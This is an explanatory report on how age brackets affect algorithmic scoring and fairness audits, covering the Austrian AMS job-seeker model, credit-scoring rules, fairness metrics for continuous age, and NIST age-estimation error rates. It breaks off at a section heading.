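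The AMS system sorted clients into three groups. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), written for the company that developed the system, sets out the thresholds for these groups. Only unsubsidised work counted as employment.

| Group | Predicted chance | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Over 66% for at least 90 days of work within 7 months | Less, because these clients would probably find work anyway |
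| Medium | Everyone else | The most |
| Low | Under 25% for at least 180 days of work within 24 months | Less, with supervision by an outside organisation |

The AMS justified reducing support for the high and low groups by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little to improve their chances. Accounts differ on how much the low group would have lost. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) write in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that these clients would have received no support measures from the AMS itself. According to PPC Land, court documents show that the low group kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of measures but not to expensive specialised training. People under 25 kept full support whatever their group.

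Holl and his co-authors published one equation in full. It predicts the short-term chance at the start of unemployment for clients with complete records for the previous four years. The last column below gives its results for their reference client, a male Austrian citizen with only compulsory schooling, no health impairment and a steady job history in services, who lives in a district with a favourable job market.

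| Age | Weight | Odds compared with under 30 | Predicted chance for the reference client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0 | 1 | 52% |
| 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 0.88 | 49% |
| 50 and over | −0.70 | 0.50 | 35% |

For this client, turning 30 lowers the prediction by about three points and turning 50 lowers it by about 14. The weight for being 50 or over is slightly larger than the one for a health impairment (−0.67) and five times the one for being a woman (−0.14), although public criticism focused on the treatment of women.

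Turning 50 could increase or reduce a person's support. Under the published equation, a 49-year-old with a predicted short-term chance between 66 and 77 per cent would move from the high to the medium group at 50 and so qualify for more help. The low group depended on a separate long-term model. If that model had the same age weights, a 49-year-old with a long-term chance between 25 and 37 per cent would fall from the medium to the low group at 50. The AMS acknowledged in a text for clients that a change of age group could change their classification. Allhutter and colleagues point out that a one-year difference in age could determine whether someone got a training course.

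These figures only approximate how the system itself worked. Achterhold and colleagues explain that the published equation simplifies a procedure that sorted clients into cells, one for each combination of features. Holl and colleagues describe a table of 81,000 such combinations, in which everyone in the same cell has the same predicted chance. The jump at 50 could therefore have been larger for some kinds of client than for others.

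### Did the weights describe the labour market?

The AMS argued that the weights were not discriminatory because they captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Older job seekers often have more trouble finding work, and a model that ignored this would overestimate their chances. This supports a lower average prediction for older people, but not a sudden drop at 50. Unless employers or benefit rules treat people very differently once they turn 50, most of the 14-point drop comes from the bracket rather than the labour market.

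The accuracy of the predictions for older clients is also unclear. The developers published hit rates (the share of predictions that turned out to be right) for nine groups of clients, including women, men and residents of three provinces, but none based on age. The rates ranged from about 80 to 91 per cent.

Achterhold and colleagues ran what they believe is the first test of the model on real data, using 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna. The version for young adults misclassified about a third of them. Half of those it put in the high group did not find enough work to meet the criterion. Because everyone in the sample was in the youngest bracket, the test provides no evidence about the weight for people over 50.

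Achterhold and colleagues report a study of a model from Belgium's Flemish employment service, which wrongly predicted long-term unemployment more often for disadvantaged groups, including older job seekers. The model was more accurate overall than a simple rule, but it produced a larger gap in these errors between groups. The harm to an older person depends on how the agency uses the prediction and, in Flanders as in Austria, would be greatest if a wrong prediction led to less help.

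The main objection from Allhutter and colleagues would apply even if every prediction were accurate. If employers avoid older applicants, few older people in past records will have found work. The agency then gives more of them low scores and offers them less training, which makes them less likely to find work, so the new records match the prediction. They note that Australia, Ireland and Sweden use similar predictions to give people at high risk of long-term unemployment extra help early on, so a low score would be an advantage for a 55-year-old there. Their objection is therefore mainly to how the AMS planned to use the score, and treating age more precisely would not resolve it.

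AlgorithmWatch's *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* reports that Johannes Kopf, the head of the agency (AMS), replied to critics that it had committed half its resources to women and that women were underrepresented in the low group. His reply does not address older men. The agency's better argument was that its advisers were more pessimistic than the software when they judged clients' chances themselves. If that was true of their judgements about older clients, removing the software would not necessarily have helped those clients.

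### The ban and the court rulings

The AMS began a pilot at the end of 2018 and planned to introduce the system nationwide in January 2021. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned it. According to a later judgment by the country's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the authority found no adequate legal basis for processing the data and considered the system a form of automated decision-making that European data protection law prohibits. Advisers had the final say, but only under internal guidelines that did not bind the agency, and some decisions might have rested on the score alone.

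The Federal Administrative Court, a lower court, lifted the ban in December 2020. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling in December 2023, after the European Court of Justice decided a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. The European court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if it plays a decisive role in what a person or company later decides.

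The Federal Administrative Court reconsidered the case and ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025. PPC Land reports that the court found that advisers interviewed clients before assessing them, were allowed to depart from the score, and could make corrections that the software did not have the ability to overwrite. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) applied the "decisive role" test again in a different case.

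By the time the AMS won in court, the system was already gone. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the agency had to delete everything connected with it in autumn 2020, which destroyed most of the value of a project that cost about 2.5 million euros. Kopf said the agency would not revive the system and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression. The case concerned data protection and the advisers' role, so it did not settle whether it is fair to lower someone's score for being over 50.

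### Age in credit scoring

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regoli and colleagues quote, forbids lenders to discriminate by age, among other grounds. Regulation B, which implements the Act, lets a lender use age in a credit score if the lender derived the score from data and can show that it is statistically sound. The score may not count an age of 62 or over against an applicant. Applicants in that age group must get at least as many points for their age as the most favoured younger group.

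Suppose a lender's data on past repayments support these points for age:

| Age | Points the data support | Points the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 to 45 | 10 | 10 |
| 46 to 61 | 20 | 20 |
| 62 and over | 12 | 20 or more |

The lender can give a 25-year-old no points because the data support it, but it cannot give a 70-year-old only 12 points for the same reason. Under the rule, the AMS's argument from accuracy can justify a lower score for people under 62 but not for anyone 62 or older. For example, a lender could lawfully give 50-year-olds a lower score than 40-year-olds if the data supported it.

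The rule can also create a jump. If the lender used exact ages, and the data supported points that fell gradually from 20 at age 50 to 12 at age 62, a 61-year-old would get about 13 points, while the rule would raise a 62-year-old's points from 12 to 20. This jump favours the older person. Regulators chose the cut-off to protect people, whereas the cut-off in the AMS model was a modelling choice.

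Europe has been less specific about age. Regoli and colleagues discuss a 2021 European Commission proposal to ban discrimination in consumer credit on every ground listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those grounds include age, but the article they quote from the proposal sets no cut-off.

There is little evidence here about how credit scores treat older people in practice. Stypinska warns that a mortgage model might rate older borrowers as more likely to default and offer them fewer loans, but her example is hypothetical, and she calls for research on the question. Younger people could also be harmed, because they have had less time to build a credit history and Regulation B lets lenders give them fewer points for their age.

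### When brackets make sense

Developers sometimes have to use age brackets because the data do not give exact ages, as with American hospital records that group everyone aged 90 or over. Exact ages would improve the predictions, but for some uses the improvement does not justify the risk to privacy.

Brackets also make a score easier to explain. The AMS expected its advisers to tell clients which factors had most influenced their classification. "You are over 50, and that lowers the score" is easy to understand, and an adviser could check the published equation with a pocket calculator. But as Allhutter and colleagues observe, such an explanation identifies the weights that apply to a client, but not what in the labour market produced them.

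A cut-off is best justified when the outcome really does change at a particular age. If people can draw a state pension from 65, many will stop looking for work at that age, and the share who find a job will fall abruptly. A smooth curve would spread the fall over several years, so it would underestimate the chances of 64-year-olds finding a job and overestimate those of 65-year-olds. A cut-off at exactly 65 avoids both errors. A model can combine it with exact age, so that the prediction changes gradually everywhere else.

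### Exact age, splines and finer brackets

The simplest alternative to brackets is to give the model age in years, with a single weight applied to each additional year. In the job example, a logistic curve that matches the true chances at 30 and 64 stays within about one percentage point of them at the ages in between, and turning 50 lowers the prediction by one point instead of 17.5. Using exact age also removes the overestimate for the oldest people, so some older people's scores fall. The prediction for a 64-year-old drops from 33 per cent to the true 26.

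A single weight for each additional year of age works well only if the effect of age is fairly steady. It cannot represent a risk that is high for the young, low in middle age and high again for the old. The Austrian weights suggest a milder version of this problem. They fall by 0.13 between the youngest and middle brackets and by another 0.57 between the middle and oldest, so the effect of age seems to grow later in life.

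A spline deals with this by joining several lines or curves at chosen ages, called knots. With straight lines and one knot at 40, the age part of the total is

b₁ × age + b₂ × max(0, age − 40)

The second term is zero up to 40 and then grows by b₂ with each year of age. The slope is therefore b₁ before 40 and b₁ + b₂ afterwards, and the two lines meet at 40 without a jump. Many splines use curves instead of straight lines, so the slope also changes gradually.

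The Austrian weights can be roughly smoothed by treating them as the values at ages 25, 40 and 57, near the middle of each bracket's working ages, and joining them with straight lines. The weight then falls by about 0.009 a year up to 40 and by about 0.034 a year after that. Turning 50 lowers the reference client's predicted chance from about 42 to 41 per cent, compared with a drop of 14 percentage points in the published equation.

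Finer brackets are easier to explain than splines, but they need more data. Suppose the job data include 300 people aged 50 to 64, with 20 at each age. The table compares the largest error caused by grouping different ages with the approximate 95 per cent margin of error caused by having few people.

| Bracket width | People in each bracket | Largest error from grouping | Margin of error from chance |
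|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 300 | 7 points | 5 points either way |
| 5 years | 100 | 2 points | 9 points either way |
| 1 year | 20 | None | 21 points either way |

One-year brackets remove the error from grouping but add a larger error from chance. The model might rate 57-year-olds well above 56-year-olds for reasons unrelated to age. A straight line fitted to the same 300 people uses all of them for every prediction. Its margin of error is about 5 points at 57 and 10 points at 50 or 64, and it has no error from grouping if the true relationship is a straight line.

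Finer age brackets would have been especially problematic in the AMS's table because they would have spread the cases over many more cells. The agency handled about 1.2 million cases a year, or about 15 for each of the 81,000 cells. Replacing the three age brackets with one for each year from 15 to 64 would have produced 1.35 million cells, more than the number of cases in a year.

A model given exact ages can still make predictions that jump at particular ages. A decision tree predicts by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, with cut-offs learned from the data, and one of those tests may well be whether someone is over 50. Averaging the predictions of many trees usually replaces one large jump with several small ones, but some of these may reflect chance patterns in the training data, especially at ages with few people.

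Splines have a similar weakness at the oldest ages. If the last knot is at 70 and only 30 people in the data are older, those 30 determine the slope from 70 onwards, and a few unusual cases can change it a lot. The error for a 90-year-old could then be larger than with a wide bracket. Developers can reduce this risk by moving the last knot to a younger age, so that more people help determine the final slope, or by penalising abrupt changes in the curve. Both remedies make predictions for the oldest people depend more on the pattern among younger people, which helps only if that pattern continues into old age.

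## Age brackets in fairness tests

Even if a model uses exact ages, auditors usually sort people into age brackets to test it for fairness, and their choice of cut-off can determine whether it passes.

Suppose hiring software screens 1,400 applicants:

| Age | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| 30s | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| 40s | 400 | 136 | 34% |
| 50s | 150 | 33 | 22% |
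| 60 and over | 50 | 5 | 10% |

The usual yardstick is the 0.80 line for adverse impact, known as the four-fifths rule, which American federal agencies set out in 1978 in guidelines on hiring procedures. The guidelines covered race, sex and ethnic origin and expressly excluded the law on age discrimination, but the rule is easy to borrow for age:

| Comparison | Older group's rate | Comparison group's rate | Impact ratio |
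|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and over with under 40 | 29% | 30% | 0.97 |
| 50 and over with under 50 | 19% | 31% | 0.61 |
| 60 and over with under 40 | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |

The software passes easily with a cut-off at 40 and fails badly with one at 50. With the cut-off at 40, two thirds of the older group are in their forties, and the software selects them more often than anyone else. Their high rate almost cancels out the low rates of the 200 applicants aged 50 and over.

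The result at 40 also depends on how many people of each age apply. If only 50 people in their forties had applied, the software would have failed the test even if the selection rate at each age had stayed the same, because the older group's rate would have been 22 per cent and the ratio 0.73.

Regoli and colleagues ask whether auditors should choose cut-offs that make the groups equal in size or follow the age divisions people use in everyday life. In this example, splitting people into equal halves would put the cut-off in the late thirties and again give a ratio of 0.97. Regoli and colleagues also point out that broad groups can hide a disadvantage to the young. For example, people under 30 might do as well overall as people over 60, while those aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65.

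### Small groups and repeated tests

Narrower brackets reveal more but contain fewer people. The software selected five of the 50 applicants aged 60 and over. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance, is about 4 to 21 per cent for their selection rate and about 0.14 to 0.77 for their impact ratio against people under 40. The whole interval for the impact ratio is below 0.80, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the software fails the test, but less sure how far the ratio falls short.

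If one of ten older applicants were selected, the rate would still be 10 per cent, but the confidence interval would run from about 2 to 40 per cent. Software that selects 30 per cent of older applicants in the long run would choose one or none out of ten about 15 per cent of the time. Under the 1978 guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 did not have to count as adverse impact if the numbers were small and the difference was not statistically significant.

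An auditor who tries several cut-offs also risks a false alarm. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference that isn't there, five independent tests have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 include many of the same people, so the actual chance is lower, but still above 5 per cent. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of the five would have to meet a 1 per cent standard. The gap for applicants aged 60 and over would still meet that standard, because if their true selection rate were 30 per cent, the chance of the software selecting five or fewer out of 50 would be less than one in a thousand. The same gap in a smaller group might not meet it.

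Testing age together with other attributes makes the groups even smaller. Splitting the age groups by sex would leave about 25 women and 25 men aged 60 and over, and dividing these further into four ethnic groups would leave about six people in each.

### Cut-offs in research data

Many fairness studies use the German credit data, which describe 1,000 borrowers and classify each as a good or bad credit risk. Researchers commonly split the borrowers at age 25. Raff, Sylvester and Mills explain in *Fair Forests* (2018) that earlier researchers turned age into two categories because their methods could not protect a numerical attribute. With this split, "age fairness" means fairness to people in their early twenties or younger. A 30-year-old and a 75-year-old are in the same group, so a method could pass the test while rejecting every applicant over 70.

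Researchers differ on which age group includes people who are exactly 25. Raff and his co-authors put them in the older group, while Ceccon and colleagues, in their experiment on removing groups from training data, put them in the younger one.

Other data sets use different age cut-offs. For the Heritage Health data, which cover hospital stays for 147,471 patients, Raff and his co-authors use 65. A method that is "fair by age" on both data sets has therefore passed two different tests, one about young people and the other about old people.

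*Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Adult data set of American incomes and divides people aged 17 to 80 into six groups, beginning with 17 to 25 and 26 to 35. The paper uses broad groups so that each has enough people, and because age often affects decisions by career stage instead of year by year. The data set has fewer older people, so keeping enough people in each group tends to require wider brackets at older ages, which makes differences between older people the hardest to see.

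### Fair at 25 but not at other ages

*Fair Forests* tested what happens at other ages when a model is made fair at one cut-off. At each step in building a decision tree, the training procedure normally picks the question that best separates good risks from bad ones. Raff and his co-authors changed the score for choosing questions:

fair score = how well the question separates good from bad risks − how well it separates people by age

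Researchers trained two decision trees, one with age split at 25 and the other with age in years. In both, a question that reveals a lot about age is chosen only if it reveals even more about credit. The researchers then measured the gap in average predictions between people below and above 25, and the largest such gap at any age cut-off.

| Decision tree | Accuracy | Gap at 25 | Largest gap at any age |
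|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9% | 3.8 points | Not reported |
| Fair at 25 | 69.9% | 0.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Fair across ages in years | 69.6% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The decision tree made fair at a cut-off of 25 had a gap more than two and a half times as large at another age. The tree trained on age in years did better, even at 25. Raff and his co-authors suggest that a single cut-off leaves room for discrimination at nearby ages, such as 21 to 24 or 26 to 30.

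These gaps are small, and in a group of 100 people one changed prediction moves the average by a percentage point. The trees may also have been close to making the same prediction for everyone. Since 70 per cent of the borrowers in the data are good risks, a model that approves everyone is 70 per cent accurate and has no gap at any age. A forest, which combines many trees, got exactly those results, so it may have scored as perfectly fair only because it approved everyone.

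Using age in years did not always help. In predicting the number of days in hospital, the tree trained that way had a slightly larger maximum gap (0.0007) than the one with a cut-off at 65 (0.0005), though both were negligible. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how large the problem is in practice. The hiring example shows that the problem can exist, since the software is almost perfectly fair at 40 and very unfair at 60.

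### Which comparison courts accept

The main American law on age discrimination at work protects people aged 40 and over, so 40 is the obvious cut-off in a lawsuit. In disparate-impact claims, workers argue that an apparently neutral practice harms older people more, and they do not have to prove that the employer intended it. Courts disagree about whether workers over 50 can ask for a higher cut-off in these claims.

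In 2009 Pittsburgh Glass Works, a maker of car windows, laid off about 100 salaried employees, and several who were over 50 sued. Their expert compared layoff rates at several age cut-offs, including 50. In Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works (2017), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware ruled that workers could bring a claim based on a subgroup such as employees aged 50 and over. It reasoned that the law prohibits discrimination because of a person's age, not because of membership in the group aged 40 and over. Favourable treatment of 42-year-olds therefore does not excuse harm to 55-year-olds. The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 1996, in the case of a 56-year-old whose employer replaced him with a 40-year-old.

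Three other federal appeals courts had already rejected subgroup claims. In 1989, the court that covers New York worried that an 85-year-old could claim discrimination even if everyone the employer hired was in their late seventies. Another court argued in 1999 that employers would have to check every subgroup, and might start considering age in layoffs to keep layoff rates even across subgroups.

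The court in Karlo answered that judges can exclude unreliable statistics. The trial judge had excluded the expert's evidence, partly because the expert had tested several age groups without a Bonferroni correction. The appeals court found the judge's approach too strict and sent the question back.

Because of this disagreement, a worker's case can depend on where the employer is. With figures like those in the hiring example, a 55-year-old in Philadelphia could rely on the ratio of 0.61, while one in New York would have to rely on 0.97. The lawsuit over Workday's screening software, which a later section covers, uses the cut-off of 40.

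### Plots and averages without a cut-off

The simplest way to avoid a cut-off is to plot a measure against age, such as the selection rate, the false negative rate or the average size of an error. The plot shows which ages do badly, by how much and in which direction.

There are usually too few people of each age to plot every year separately, so auditors smooth the curve. The estimate for age 63, for example, might also use people aged 60 to 66. The auditor has to choose the width of this window, which raises some of the same problems as choosing a cut-off. In the hiring example, a window that gave equal weight to everyone aged 50 and over would put the selection rate of a 62-year-old at 19 per cent, almost twice the rate for people aged 60 and over. A plot also has no pass mark, so it is harder to use in a rule.

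Generalized demographic parity reduces such a plot to one number. Ordinary demographic parity requires the same average prediction, or the same selection rate, in every group. The generalized version measures how far the average at each age is from the overall average:

GDP = sum over all ages of [share of people at age a × |m(a) − m|]

Here m(a) is the average prediction at age a, and m is the average for everyone. For a continuous attribute, *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) writes the sum as an integral.

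In the hiring example, the overall selection rate is 29.6 per cent. The five age groups differ from it by 0.4, 0.4, 4.4, 7.6 and 19.6 percentage points. Weighting these gaps by the size of each group gives a GDP of 3.0 points. That sounds minor because people aged 60 and over are only 3.6 per cent of the applicants, so their gap of almost 20 points adds just 0.7 to the total. GDP also does not reflect the direction of the gaps, so it would be the same if every gap were reversed and the software favoured the oldest applicants by almost 20 points.

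*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) instead uses the variance of the average prediction across ages, which gives more weight to large gaps because it squares them. In the hiring example, people aged 60 and over account for 54 per cent of the variance and 23 per cent of GDP. The variance still doesn't show the direction of the gaps.

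Both measures depend on good estimates of the average at each age. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) uses kernel smoothing for a related measure, which averages over people of similar ages and gives the closest ones the most weight. This is manageable for age alone but not for many attributes at once. Petrulionyte and her co-authors note that the original software for GDP calculates averages at 18 values of each attribute. Age and income together need 324 combinations, and ten attributes need about 3.6 trillion.

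### Correlation measures

Another approach is to measure how closely predictions are related to age. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well a straight line describes the relationship. It can miss other patterns completely. Suppose an insurer charges 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds the same high premium and 50-year-olds a low one, with equal numbers of customers at each age. The correlation between age and premium is zero, although age determines the premium.

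Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, propose using the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) maximal correlation for attributes such as age. It is the highest correlation that can be reached by first transforming the two quantities in any way:

HGR(age, prediction) = maximum over f and g of ρ(f(age), g(prediction))

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation, and f and g are functions that replace each age and each prediction with another number. In the insurance example, f can replace each age with its distance from 50, which turns 20, 50 and 80 into 30, 0 and 30. These distances have a correlation of 1 with the premium, so the HGR correlation is 1. According to *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019), the HGR correlation is zero only when the two quantities are independent.

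For a yes-or-no decision, the best f replaces each age with its selection rate, and the square of the HGR correlation is the variance of those rates divided by the variance of the decisions. With the five groups in the hiring example, this is 0.00255 / 0.208, or 0.012, so the HGR correlation is 0.11. This value would be hard to explain to a rejected applicant, and it looks negligible on a scale from 0 to 1 even though the software selects people aged 60 and over at a third of the rate for people under 40.

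HGR is also hard to estimate because f and g can be any functions, so they can fit chance patterns. Suppose the 1,400 applicants were spread over 50 different ages, and f could take a separate value for each. Software that ignored age would still typically produce an HGR correlation of about 0.19, more than the 0.11 in the example. Methods such as those in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) restrict which functions f and g can be. This makes the problem more manageable, but the result then depends on the restrictions.

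Petrulionyte and her co-authors argue that full independence, which an HGR of zero requires, is sometimes more than is necessary for fairness, and that equal averages may be enough. But age groups with equal average scores can still receive very different decisions. Suppose every 30-year-old has a credit score of 50, while half of 70-year-olds score 20 and half score 80. The average is 50 at both ages. A lender that requires a score of 40 will accept all the 30-year-olds and half the 70-year-olds, while one that requires 60 will accept none of the 30-year-olds and half the 70-year-olds. The HGR correlation would be above zero because the scores depend on age, but GDP calculated on the scores would be zero.

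*Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026) measures fairness in rankings using Kendall's correlation, which compares people in pairs. It takes the number of pairs in which the older person ranks lower, subtracts the number in which the older person ranks higher, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. The fairness score is 1 minus the absolute value of this correlation, so a score of 1 is perfectly fair.

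The fairness score was 0.72 for COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and 0.98 for the German credit data. Ferrara and colleagues ranked the German borrowers by loan size, so 0.98 means that loan size neither rises nor falls much with age. It does not measure whether lenders treat age groups fairly in deciding who gets credit.

Because the score ignores the sign of the correlation, 0.72 doesn't show whether COMPAS gives higher risk scores to the young or the old. Kendall's correlation also misses patterns that change direction, so the insurer that charges both 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds more would get a perfect score of 1.

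Ferrara and colleagues also compared ways of making a ranking fairer. To reach the same fairness score, methods that first sorted people into two to ten brackets had to change the original ranking more than their own method, which uses exact values. This supports their argument that brackets discard useful information, though the comparison favours their method because it directly optimises the score used to judge fairness.

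### Finding the affected ages

Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, object that HGR and similar measures do not show which groups are worse off. They let software search for the brackets that reveal the largest differences. With two groups, it looks for the cut-off that maximises

share of people above the cut-off × share below it × (difference in rates)²

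In the hiring example, this search would put the cut-off at 50 because it takes into account the size of the groups as well as the gap between their selection rates. The largest simple gap, which Raff and his co-authors call maximum discrimination, is at 60, where the selection rates are 10 and 30 per cent. With three groups, the search would separate people under 50, people in their fifties, and people aged 60 and over.

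A search for the largest gap will also find gaps caused by chance, so an auditor should check the chosen brackets on new data. Shilova and colleagues found that their skin-tone groups were stable across two collections of face photographs, but they did not test age.

All of these measures except plots of errors compare predictions without accounting for whether the true outcome also varies with age. A good model of heart disease would fail most of them because older people have more heart disease. *FairReweighing* (2025) instead measures separation, which requires predictions to be unrelated to age among people with the same true outcome. One way to test this is to train a model to estimate people's ages from their outcomes, then add the predictions as a second input. If the estimates improve, the predictions contain information about age that the outcomes don't explain. This test needs no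 age cut-off, but it requires reliable data on outcomes, which employers rarely have for applicants they rejected.

### Unbiased binning

Brackets can also introduce bias before anyone trains or tests a model. Organisations often sort values such as income into brackets before sharing data, and some brackets may then contain far more people from one group than others do. Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*, developed a way to choose cut-offs so that every bracket has the same mix of groups as the whole data set:

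members of the group in the bracket / people in the bracket = members of the group in the data / people in the data

The paper illustrates the method with 16 people sorted by income, eight from each of two groups. Four brackets of four people would put three members of one group and one of the other in the lowest bracket. The method instead goes up the list and calculates each group's share of the people so far. It allows a cut-off only where that share equals the group's share of the full data, which here is one half. This gives brackets of six, two, four and four people, each with equal numbers from both groups.

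Perfectly balanced brackets may be very uneven in size, or may not exist. When the researchers divided credit amounts in the German data into three brackets and tried to balance men and women, about a third of their attempts had no exact solution. Allowing each group's share to differ by up to three percentage points gave a solution every time, usually with brackets of almost equal size.

They also tested the effect on models that predict which loans are risky. They sorted age, credit amount and loan duration into six brackets each, first using brackets of equal size and then using brackets that roughly halved the imbalance between the sexes. Among the equal-sized brackets, those for age were the most unbalanced. In at least one of them, the proportion of women differed by 25 percentage points from the proportion in the whole data set. The table shows the results for logistic regression.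 The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of risky loans the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

| | Equal-size brackets | About half the imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio between the sexes | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy | 67% | 70% |
| F1 score | 0.25 | 0.18 |

A second type of model gave similar results. The improvement in fairness is real but small, since a ratio of 0.94 already passes the four-fifths rule. Part of the improvement may have come from a less useful model. Its accuracy of 70 per cent is again what a model would achieve by approving everyone, and its lower F1 score means it was worse at identifying risky loans.

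This experiment changed the age brackets to protect women, so it doesn't show whether the method reduces age bias. The method could in principle be used for that, for example by choosing salary brackets that each contain the same proportion of people over 50. The developer would still have to choose 50 as the cut-off, and the brackets might not be balanced for people over 65.

The method also works worst for the features that reveal the most about age. In simulations where the averages of two groups were one standard deviation apart, only one of 30 data sets had an exactly balanced solution. Graduation years would be even harder to balance, because people under and over 50 mostly graduated in different years, so almost any bracket would contain mainly one group. Even when each feature is balanced, several together may reveal a person's age group.

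## Face, emotion and speech recognition for older people

Software that estimates people's ages from photographs provides the clearest example of errors measured at every age. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, publicly tests this software and separately tests software that decides whether two photographs show the same person. People often call both "facial recognition", but NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation Age Estimation* explains that they use different kinds of neural network, trained for different goals. A system could estimate an 85-year-old's age as 70 and still match her face to her passport photograph.

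When face, emotion or speech recognition software performs poorly for older people, the cause could be a shortage of training data on them, or the task could be harder because older faces and voices may carry less of the information the software needs.

### Estimating age from a photograph

Age-estimation software estimates a person's age in years from one photograph, using clues such as wrinkles, skin texture and face shape. These clues may become less precise late in life, because sun, smoking and illness have had longer to make people of the same age look different.

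*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the mean absolute error in age estimation for every year of age from 0 to 90. The photographs come from visa applications made in Mexico. The table summarises the results of 18 algorithms in the August 2025 update, with errors in years.

| Age | Photographs | Lowest error | Median error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
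| 50 | 64,896 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 65 | 34,834 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 75 | 13,197 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| 85 | 2,206 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| 89 | 907 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 13.3 |

The median error hardly changes between 50 and 65, but doubles by 85. A bracket of "65 and over" would hide most of this rise, because it would contain far more photographs of people in their late sixties than in their late eighties. The rise is too large to be chance. If individual errors at 85 have a standard deviation of 5 years, an average over 2,206 photographs is accurate to within about 0.2 years.

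Two of the 18 algorithms did slightly better at 85 than at 50. One, from the company Idemia, had an error of 3.5 years at 50 and 3.4 at 85. The other, from Incode, had an error between 3.0 and 3.3 years at every age from 60 to 79, compared with 4.0 at 25. Another algorithm, inbut-000, was much worse for young people, with an error of 11.7 years at 17 and 9.3 at 25, compared with 3.5 at 65 and 5.8 at 85.

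### Too little data or a harder signal?

Every algorithm processed the same photographs. For 85-year-olds, the best algorithm's age estimates were off by 3.4 years on average, and the median algorithm's by 7.4 years. At least 4 years of the median algorithm's error were therefore avoidable and must come from the algorithm or its training data rather than the photographs.

A low error at a single age can be misleading because an algorithm's estimates may cluster around certain ages. One of CyberLink's algorithms came within three years of the true age for 56 per cent of 54-year-olds, 23 per cent of 70-year-olds and 58 per cent of 79-year-olds. It probably gave too many people an age in the fifties or late seventies. Idemia's low error at 85 doesn't seem to result from such clustering, since the same algorithm's error stayed between 3.1 and 4.0 years at every age from 60 to 85. It then rose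 to 6.1 years at 90.

The first edition of the report, from May 2024, includes an extreme case. Hanaoka and colleagues found that an algorithm from Neurotechnology had an error of 11.4 years at 75, and that the error then grew by almost a year with each year of age. These errors must nearly all be underestimates, because an overestimate of 24 years would make a 90-year-old 114. Subtracting the error from the true age therefore gives roughly the average estimate:

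| True age | Mean absolute error | Approximate average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 11.4 | 64 |
| 80 | 15.2 | 65 |
| 85 | 19.3 | 66 |
| 90 | 24.1 | 66 |

Neurotechnology's algorithm estimated almost the same age for 90-year-olds as for 75-year-olds. Other algorithms could tell these groups apart in the same photographs, so the images contained enough information to do so. Either an open-ended top age bracket in the training data or a severe shortage of faces over 65 would produce this pattern, but the test results can't show which was responsible. Neurotechnology has since submitted another algorithm.

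Most algorithms have a milder version of this problem, and it can arise even when training works as intended. Suppose a face gives a reading of age that is right on average but has random error with a standard deviation of 6 years. Suppose also that the ages in the training data follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 15. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is then

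estimate = 40 + [15² / (15² + 6²)] × (reading − 40)

The fraction in brackets is 0.86, so every estimate moves 14 per cent of the way towards 40. On average, the software underestimates the age of 85-year-olds by about 6 years and overestimates the age of 15-year-olds by about 3.

Training on a wider spread of ages, with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 25, would shrink the error at 85 to about 2 years. Halving the random error in the reading, for example with sharper photographs, would have the same effect. Scarce data and a weak signal thus both make software underestimate old people's ages, so an auditor who finds this error cannot tell from it alone which is the cause.

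NIST's results for ages 14 to 52 in another set of photographs, taken in American immigration offices, fit this account. On average, Dermalog's first algorithm overestimated the age of 14-year-olds and underestimated that of 52-year-olds in all 12 combinations of sex and region of birth. Its average error at 52 ranged from 1.1 years for men from eastern Europe to 5.8 years for women from West Africa. An algorithm from Incode largely avoided the problem. Its average error at 52 was never more than 1.7 years, and it overestimated age in seven of the groups and underestimated it in five.

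### Progress that misses the oldest

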